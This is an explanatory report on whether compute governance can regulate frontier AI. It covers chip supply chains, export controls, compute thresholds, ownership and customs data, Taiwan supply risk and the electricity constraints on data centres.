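# Can Compute Governance and Frontier AI Regulation Work? Chip Supply, Physical Limits and Political Obstacles

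## What compute governance is and what would make it feasible

Compute governance means regulating AI development by controlling AI hardware or using information about it. "Compute" means computing power and, by extension, the chips and data centres that supply it. Governments already practise compute governance. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union places extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. People disagree, on both engineering and political grounds, about whether such rules can steer frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

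### Chips, data and algorithms

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers gather an enormous amount of text, images and code, then run a program that has the network make predictions about this data, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Training takes three technical inputs: data, algorithms (the network's design and the training procedure) and compute, along with skilled people to combine them.

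The stage that uses the most computation is pre-training, in which the model acquires its broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training lasts weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses, with less computation and more human labour. After release, answering users also takes computation, which engineers call inference, and developers now get better answers by letting a model compute for longer before it replies.

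Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single multiplication or addition. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Laws use both measures, which are easy to confuse.

An AI chip is a processor that does huge amounts of this arithmetic in parallel. Making one takes a chain of firms. A designer such as Nvidia or Google draws up the layout, which takes a year or longer for a leading chip, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. A factory then builds the circuits on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, and prints the finest patterns by extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Other firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data at high speed. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into a working chip. *What you need to know about AI chips*,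 by the research group Epoch AI, reports that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading chips and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all EUV machines.

Hardware is the easiest AI input for governments to control because the others are so easy to copy. Once a researcher publishes an algorithm, no authority can recall it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the fullest statement of the case for compute governance, cites the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A finished model is also hard to control, because its weights are a file that someone can publish or steal, and a single copy may run on a few dozen chips. The paper therefore argues that rules on how people use AI will not be enough against the worst risks, and that regulators also need some control over development,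 when the developer still needs a large number of chips in one place.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues rest their case on four properties. Chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and they come from a concentrated supply chain.

Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Such a site needs permits, a grid connection and a building the size of several football fields. An owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, but this would cost more. The larger difficulty is that satellite images do not show what the machines in a data centre are computing, and most large data centres hold ordinary hardware.

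Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Anyone who wants to compute must own chips or rent them, and the holder can cut off a customer by disconnecting the machine. While one customer uses a chip, nobody else can. This power belongs to whoever has the chip, so a government's control weakens once the hardware leaves the country.

Chips are also easy to count, and their speeds are on the specification sheet. To add up different models, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database does this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from these specified speeds. It is harder to establish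 what a customer did with the chips than to count them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check.

Concentration strengthens the other three properties because a regulator has few firms to watch and rivals cannot enter quickly. EUV lithography, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But this concentration may not last, because a country that loses access to foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

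Sastry and colleagues rated compute "high" on all four properties and gave no other input (data, algorithms or talent) a high mark on any. These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. Several of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, called suspicion of bias towards AI developers "healthy". It also warned that control over compute can invade privacy and entrench the power of whoever holds it.

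### The main kinds of rule

Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Since October 2022 they have covered advanced AI chips bound for China. The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026 and also covers chips that never enter China. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will serve a data centre giving "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments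 by computing remotely.

A compute threshold imposes duties on developers of any model trained with more than a stated number of FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models above 10^25 FLOP must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In March 2024, three or four models exceeded the EU threshold and none exceeded the US one, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024). The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to an *International AI Safety Report* estimate cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A fixed threshold also corresponds to greater capability over time,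 because the training compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

Cloud providers can report on AI development because most developers rent their chips. To bill customers, providers already record which chips each one used and for how long. "Know your customer" rules, borrowed from banking, would also require them to check who the customer is and report very large jobs. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, is one weaker version. It would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries but not require them to, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

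Caps and bans are the most restrictive proposals. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and allies unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Developers would need the department's permission to work on "advanced" AI, and the department could revise that threshold as the technology changed (Wilkins 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). California's SB 27, introduced on December 7, 2026, would limit the percentage of its compute that a very large developer may use for frontier research and development, according to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. Developers would also have to publish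 monthly figures, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their compute (Data Governance Signal, *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*). Neither bill is law. Some treaty proposals would cap training worldwide.

### Physical limits and legal limits

Physical limits slow AI regardless of the law. Epoch AI judged that high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025, and it held back every buyer, ally or rival. Legal limits are enforced through physical bottlenecks. For example, a government can license the exports of a single lithography firm even if it cannot monitor every programmer.

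Whether an input limits AI growth and whether governments can use it to control AI are separate questions that need separate evidence. Electricity may hold back the whole industry, but it is a poor point of control because so many producers sell it. EUV machines are a good point of control even in a year when memory is the scarce input. As long as buyers want more chips than factories can make, refusing an export licence probably sends the chips to another buyer and leaves the world total about the same. Export controls can therefore change who leads in AI without slowing AI as a whole, so their success does not prove that a global slowdown is achievable.

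### Four tests of feasibility

A compute rule is feasible if it passes four tests, and failing any one of them is enough to sink it.

A bottleneck is useful only if losing access to the controlled item prevents or delays what the rule is meant to prevent. It will not if the developer can compensate with a larger number of older chips, better algorithms, or extra computation when the model is used. The *International AI Safety Report* adds two more ways around the control: distillation, which trains a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one, and training spread over several data centres.

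To enforce the rule, the authorities have to be able to find and punish violations. Ansari observes that chip export controls depend on being able to check who is using a chip after its sale and to notice when it is sent on through a third country. The controls themselves don't provide these abilities. Ansari also finds that the hardware mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least developed.

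Someone with the power to adopt the rule has to do so over the objections of those it would burden, and the rule then has to last, both politically and technically. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, was adopted but did not last. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025. Four months later, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, and the BIS rule of November 2026 formally removed most of it. The executive order with the 10^26 threshold lasted about fifteen months. An administration can adopt such measures without a vote in Congress, and its successor can drop them the same way.

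The tests also conflict. Voluntary reporting by cloud providers should be fairly easy to pass but would constrain hardly anyone. A permit system for advanced AI would constrain the largest companies in the world, which would probably fight it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which the American order applied, in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can theoretically do 10^15 FLOP a second, roughly the speed of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, but the run achieves only 40% of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other.

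Chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000

The 29,000 H100s needed for the run cost about $1 billion at their release price of $34,000 each. At around 1,000 watts per chip, doubled to cover servers, networking and cooling as Epoch AI suggests, the site draws nearly 60 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But the world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so the run needs only about one chip in every 500. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates are uncertain by around a factor of two, so a shortfall of 29,000 chips would not show up in them.

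The number of chips needed also depends heavily on the assumptions. A developer willing to take a full year needs only about 7,900 chips. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years about 3,200 chips could reach the same capability in the original 100 days.

Besides large training runs, the 2023 order required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. That is equivalent to 100,000 H100s, so a company could have carried out a reportable training run on a cluster too small to report. The new BIS threshold, by contrast, may be too low. A cluster of 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete such a run, so the rule reaches customers far below the scale of frontier training.

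### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

Calculations like this can show what a training run requires, but not whether a government could stop one. Industry data and engineering forecasts help in judging whether a bottleneck is a real constraint and how long it will last. Measurements of compute and capability show how much a developer loses without chips, but they describe past methods, and a new one may break the trend. US export controls are the closest thing to a real trial, but China's AI industry was changing for other reasons at the same time. Smuggling cases show only the methods of smugglers who were caught. Technical tests show whether a device works, usually with a cooperative owner, but not whether any state will require it.

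Evidence on adoption and durability comes instead from the histories of bills, campaign spending records, opinion polls and comparisons with older technologies such as nuclear power. Good results on one test cannot make up for missing evidence on another, because a popular rule can be unenforceable and a technically sound one can fail to become law. Lawmakers also face what the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt rules that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave the public unprotected in the meantime.

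## Industry data on who makes AI chips and how fast supply grows

Company accounts, customs records and analysts' estimates show how few firms make AI chips and how fast their output grows. Nvidia's B300 is a good chip to follow through the supply chain because it provided most of the computing power Nvidia was selling by the end of 2025.

### From a design to a working server

Nvidia designs the B300 but does not manufacture it. The other leading American designers are AMD, Google and Amazon. According to Epoch AI, Google gets help from the chip firm Broadcom, and Amazon from Marvell and Alchip. A newcomer can therefore buy much of the engineering, but good software for running models on the chip is harder to get. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's, and expects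 Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Still, a large buyer can get AI chips without relying on Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power was equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total.

Only ASML sells EUV lithography machines, and China has the strongest motive to build its own. China has invested more than $150 billion in semiconductors since 2015, but Portulans Institute's *China's Critical Technology Surge* (2025) still identifies lithography as the critical constraint on full Chinese production of AI chips.

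TSMC makes the processors for all four American designers, including the B300's. It has the vast majority of the world's most advanced manufacturing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. A new competitor would presumably take longer to start production than TSMC has taken in Arizona, because it would first have to learn how to make these chips. TSMC has been expanding its plans in Arizona since 2020, and by early 2026 one of six planned factories was running, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

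Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Each B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it, about twice as much as Nvidia's older H200. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026), Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. If that is right, even these established makers need more than a year and a half to catch up with demand.

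TSMC also does the packaging. Its method, CoWoS, places processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, with denser wiring than conventional packaging can achieve. Packaging capacity seems quicker to add, since TSMC eased a severe shortage within about a year. China does well in ordinary assembly and packaging, so this may be the step where a Chinese entrant would have the least catching up to do.

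Other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, then build most of the servers. Nvidia's newest chips usually come in racks of 72, which cost $3 million or more. Much of the server assembly happens in Taiwan. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that data-processing machines, not all of them for AI, made up a third of the $574 billion of goods Taiwan exported between January and August 2026. Server assembly is also the easiest step to set up elsewhere. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* shows that AI-related exports to the US from Mexico and Vietnam each roughly doubled in the year to mid-2025.

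These examples suggest that server assembly is the quickest to enter, at perhaps a year, followed by a leading factory at well over five years and EUV lithography at more than ten, though none of them gives a firm entry time.

### The component in shortest supply

Memory is probably what limits the output of AI chips in late 2026. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging. The table gives estimates by Epoch AI of how much of each component the four American designers used, and by Epoch AI of how they divided their spending. (The remaining 9% or so went on auxiliary parts.)

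| Component | Suppliers | Share of 2025 supply used by the four designers | Share of their component spending, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | Over 90% | 15% |
| Advanced processor wafers | Mostly TSMC | About 12% | 13–14% |

The low share of advanced wafers that goes to AI chips matters most here. Phones, PCs and networking equipment use most of these wafers, so an AI chip designer that wants more can outbid the phone makers. Memory has hardly any other buyers left to outbid, and output rises only when suppliers open new production lines. Packaging falls between the two. Epoch AI puts the four designers' share of it at 80–85% after TSMC's expansion, which left a little capacity for others.

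The actions of suppliers and their customers point the same way. All three memory makers are effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the ASML machines in them. TSMC planned to invest up to $56 billion in 2026. AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?* (2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, came to believe in the demand only after months of talks with customers, who "have shown me the evidence that AI really helps their business." According to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, TSMC has since kept its spending near the top of the planned range while warning that capacity remains tight.

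A supplier's warnings of scarcity deserve some suspicion because they support high prices. Spending of $50 billion is better evidence. Wei's caution also shows that the limit on supply is partly economic, because a new factory takes years to pay for itself and TSMC will not build for demand it expects to disappear.

The scarce component may change again. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, which uses a newer TSMC process, and Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. A rule written around today's scarce component could therefore be out of date within two years, while the number of suppliers changes much more slowly.

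### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from revenue. For Nvidia, it takes the company's quarterly revenue from AI hardware, divides this among chip models using executives' remarks to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. The result depends heavily on that price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue through October 2025 to the H100 and H200, excluding China. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

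In late 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave sales figures that allow a rare check on Epoch AI's estimates. He said Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so the larger error was about 15%. That is close for an estimate built from press reports and earnings calls, but the test is not fully independent because Epoch AI had adjusted some of the prices in its model in light of Huang's figures.

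Google does not sell most of its chips, so Epoch AI cannot start from sales revenue. It instead estimates what Google pays Broadcom, then works out a price per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon.

On these counts, the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023, when the H100 arrived, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further since then, but Epoch AI finds that the slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Rubin sales appear in Nvidia's accounts. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips. A regulator who counts only operations per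 second will therefore miss some of the growth.

Fast growth helps a government that starts late. If the total stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, the share of it sold in the latest year is

1 − 1/2.5 = 60%

and the share sold in the latest two years is 1 − 1/2.5² = 84%. A government that began registering every new chip today would thus have most of the world's AI compute on its register within a year, without tracing a single old chip. If growth slowed, this would take longer.

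### Owners, users and locations

Ownership is even more concentrated than the sales figures suggest. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held about a quarter, most of it in its own TPUs. This concentration makes reporting rules and customer checks easier to apply, since five companies under US law could supply most of the information.

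However, the company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's. Google and Meta also use large numbers of chips for advertising, search and recommendations. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20–30% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the AI labs inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. The Google and Meta figure rests on a guess that each lab uses half of its parent company's chips. The figure for the other three depends on how long new chips wait to be installed. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running.

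If this is even roughly right, it would be hard to slow frontier AI by restricting the supply of new chips. The leading developers used less than half of the existing supply, so even with no new chips, they could in principle double their compute by outbidding everyone else for the rest. A freeze on chip sales would raise their costs long before it limited their training runs.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where AI chips went. It reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Other methods give a similar American share but a different Chinese one. Epoch AI's ownership data give Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025. A count of known AI supercomputers published by the Federal Reserve works out to about 69% for the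 US and 18% for China in July 2025, though it covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. These methods measure different things, and the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Even so, 5% to 18% is too wide a range to tell whether a rule has changed China's share by a few points.

Customs records also have gaps and inconsistencies. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) found that domestic production and reported chip imports account for only half of the chips the US consumes. The rest presumably arrives inside finished goods such as servers and phones. Analysts of AI hardware therefore look at trade in servers and parts, but the customs codes for these also cover ordinary computers, and officials in different countries apply them differently. In July 2025, by the Federal Reserve's figures, the US recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under one such code, while Taiwan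 recorded only $3.9 billion of exports to the US. The two countries' totals across all three codes the Federal Reserve uses were close, at $12.9 billion and $13.3 billion, because the discrepancy came from the two customs services putting the same goods in different categories.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz treats this gap as a possible sign of smuggling. The totals alone can't show whether the gap comes from smuggling or from officials classifying the same goods under different codes.

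Even perfect customs data would show only where a chip crossed a border, not where it later moved within a country or whether a customer abroad was renting it. Sales data also do not show where a chip ends up, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer. That customer may be a server assembler that receives the chip weeks or months before it reaches a data centre.

### A supply shock in Taiwan

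TSMC's position makes Taiwan the most obvious single point of failure in the chip supply chain. In October 2026, Epoch AI published Daniel Carey's model of what would happen if supply from Taiwan were disrupted or the chip trade fragmented. In the model, China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States.

The model traces chips through input-output tables, which list how much each industry in each country buys from every other industry. These tables reveal indirect dependence. Suppose that chips make up 30 cents of every dollar of servers, and servers make up 20 cents of every dollar of cloud services. Each dollar of cloud services then contains 6 cents of chips, although the cloud company bought none directly. If A is the matrix of all such shares, economists add up the chains of every length with the series

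I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

where each further term adds one more link. They can then reduce the chips from one country and calculate how much output elsewhere depended on them. The OECD's *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* used tables of this type in which chips have their own industry instead of being mixed in with computers and other electronics.

China's exposure is probably high because its factories put foreign chips into so much of the world's electronics. The finding covers whole economies, so American AI could still be hit hard, especially since most of the world's AI compute goes to the US. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that American leadership in AI depends on Taiwanese suppliers, so a war over the island would put the industry at risk. Basic input-output models also assume that firms use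 inputs in fixed proportions, so they tend to overstate the damage where buyers can find substitutes or draw on stocks. That assumption is more reasonable for the most advanced chips, which have few substitutes.

A ratio of 2.7 also doesn't show how large either loss would be. Bloomberg Economics (2026) put the cost of a US-China war over Taiwan at about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of the world's output. That estimate covers the whole war, not just the loss of chips, so the two results are not directly comparable. But it suggests why no government would cut off Taiwanese supply to regulate AI. Even the strongest chokepoint is of little use to a regulator unless someone can restrict a small part of the supply and let the rest through.

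### From concentration to control

Many arguments for compute governance quickly conclude that chip supply can be controlled because few firms make the chips. For example, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues in two sentences that the best chips come from TSMC, which is within the US sphere of influence because it depends on equipment from America and its allies.

Recent experience with memory supports this view. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New US export controls then effectively closed the Chinese market to Samsung, even though it is a South Korean company. Epoch AI expects the lack of foreign memory to hold down Huawei's output, which it already puts at under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026. Meanwhile, American chip designers were increasing their orders, and by the second half of 2025 they took nearly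 all of the world's supply. The controls changed who got the memory, but there is no sign that they reduced the total supply.

American policy now explicitly protects chip supply for US customers. To get a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 in China, an exporter has to show that the sale will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to those customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. A government that wanted to slow AI everywhere would need chip suppliers to turn away their best customers at home as well, which nobody has tried.

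It would also need several governments to agree. The machines come from the Netherlands and the processors from Taiwan, while most of the memory makers are South Korean and the leading designers are American. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and distinguishes the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where it produces. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. The report concludes that neither headquarters nor production in a country is enough to establish government control.

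Taiwan has the most to lose from a general limit. Its exports other than chips and AI servers have fallen by 40% since 2022, according to the Lowy Institute's *Taiwan's two-speed AI economy*, so a cap on AI hardware would hurt the part of its economy that is still growing. Other allies could profit by staying out. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a complete break in the chip trade between the US and China. It estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would gain a combined $62 billion or so and mainland Chinese firms $9 billion. Long opposes broad export controls, and the model assumes an extreme case and covers all semiconductors, not just AI chips. A shift of sales in this direction is still plausible, and it gives each ally a reason to let the US bear the losses alone.

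Regulating chip designers would give a government less control than regulating chip manufacturers. A rule that bound only Nvidia would have missed Google's TPUs, which already made up about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But both companies depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers, so competition between designers would do less to weaken a rule that applied to the factories.

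Controls at a chokepoint also depend on the firm there checking who its customers are. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes a "massive failure" of the controls at TSMC in September 2024 and attributes it to a lack of basic due diligence at the company. This happened even though concentration had given the authorities a single, well-known firm to watch, one under close political attention.

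China can also retaliate. It has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy come from there, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026). AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) describes American self-sufficiency as unrealistic but argues that second suppliers and mineral reserves could greatly reduce China's leverage. Until the US has them, it cannot tighten its own chokepoints without risking a shortage of materials for its chip factories.

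## Engineering forecasts of electricity, data centres and money

A developer with enough chips still has to house them, power them and pay for them. If buildings, electricity or money run short, frontier AI development will slow down whether or not anyone regulates it.

### A forecast from 2024

In 2024 the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether that pace could physically continue for the rest of the decade. If it did, the largest runs would reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, some 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

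Epoch AI considered four things that could limit training: electricity, chips, data and time. Time is a limit because the chips must process one batch of data and update the model's weights before starting on the next. Larger batches mean fewer updates, but beyond a certain size they stop helping much. A developer can therefore fit only so much training into a few months, however many chips it owns. Epoch AI calls this limit the latency wall.

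For electricity, chips and data, the researchers projected the supply in 2030 from the plans of utilities and chipmakers and from analysts' forecasts. They then estimated how much of it one company could use for one run, and converted that into FLOP. American data centres, for example, had about 40 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring this to 90 GW by 2030, of which ordinary computing would need 60 GW. If the largest AI company held a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into a single run, it would have

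30 GW × 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 8 GW

The run itself would need a little less than that. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on a 27-megawatt (MW) cluster. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected better chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training to cut the power needed by a factor of 24, which leaves about 6 GW.

| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
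|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (short pieces of text, or the equivalent in images and sound) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, with electricity the first limit and chips the second. The estimates support the claim of feasibility better than the order of the limits. Latency would clearly limit only much larger runs, but the ranges for electricity and chips overlap so much that either could be the first limit.

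The electricity forecast, which Epoch AI had called conservative, turned out much too low. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of AI data centres worldwide at about 30 GW by the end of 2025. Since about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States, the American share was perhaps 22 GW, already most of the 30 GW calculated for 2030. A 1 GW campus, the low end of the range for 2030, was running by November 2026.

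Training runs may not have grown as fast as data centres. The largest run probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and five more years of fourfold annual growth would bring it to 10^29, half the figure in the forecast. The assumption that a company would put 80% of its capacity into training also looks doubtful. Epoch AI later estimated that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If training got a third of capacity, the largest run in the calculation above would get 3.3 GW instead of 8 GW.

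### How a data centre gets its power

A developer that wants grid power applies to the local utility, which checks whether its lines, substations and power plants could carry the extra load at peak demand. If they can't, the developer waits for upgrades and often has to put up money for them. The site also needs heavy circuit breakers and large transformers to lower the grid's high voltage to a usable level. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, describe utilities that promise a developer 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because this equipment is unavailable. Their employer, the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracks data centres and power plants for investors and industry.

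The table compares their estimates with those in Epoch AI's 2024 study, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) and *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

| Step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Building a large AI data centre | Just over 1 to 3.6 years | GlobeSt |
| Delivery of transformers | 2–3 years; 3–4 for those at power plants | *The IEA Weighs in*; Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
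| Delivery of gas turbines | 3–5 years | Both of these |
| Planning and building an efficient gas power plant | 4–6 years | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| New transmission line | About 10 years | Epoch AI |

New transmission lines take by far the longest. A data centre next to a strong substation with spare capacity may need none, so its schedule depends mainly on construction. Elsewhere, two or three new generations of chips could come out before the line is ready.

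Places with spare grid capacity are getting scarce. Grid operators count only the power they can rely on when demand peaks, so they give little credit to solar panels, whose output falls sharply as evening demand rises. SemiAnalysis estimates that, counted this way, the US adds barely 15 GW a year, some of which factories and homes need. It expects 21 GW of new American data centres in 2026 alone, and no spare capacity nationally by 2027. The 2027–28 capacity auction held by PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the mid-Atlantic, fell about 6.5 GW short of PJM's reserve target.

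Long queues for grid connections are weaker evidence of scarce electricity than they look, because many requests are speculative. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) judged that 311 GW of this was phantom demand from data centres that nobody was seriously building. Applying was cheap, and speculative requests began to slow after Texas introduced a $100,000 minimum fee and asked applicants to prove that they controlled a site.

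A developer can also generate its own power on site, usually from gas, with turbines, engines or fuel cells. Elon Musk's company xAI did this in 2024 and built a cluster of 100,000 chips in four months, according to SemiAnalysis. Without the grid as a backup, though, the owner has to install more generators than the site normally needs. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the surplus at 30% to 70%. AI is also hard for a small power plant to supply, because the load can swing by more than half the site's capacity within a second. Batteries absorb these swings, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of them by 2030.

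Some companies save money by accepting more outages. Data centres traditionally aimed to be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Many of Meta's new AI sites aim for 99%, which allows more than three and a half days, and have no backup generators. Lower reliability targets make on-site power much more competitive with the grid.

### Can money get around the power shortage?

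In 2025 CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* called electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on expanding American computing. The IEA's forecast gives this view some support. It has data centres' electricity use doubling from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's total, and use by AI-focused data centres tripling. Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year, half the 50% of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware gets roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, so the computing done with that electricity would grow about

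1.25 × 1.4 ≈ 1.75-fold a year

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so the IEA's forecast implies a marked slowdown. This is partly because of electricity, but the IEA also allows for the memory shortage. Its central forecast for 2030 has barely changed since 2025 because more companies want to build data centres, but the bottlenecks have also tightened.

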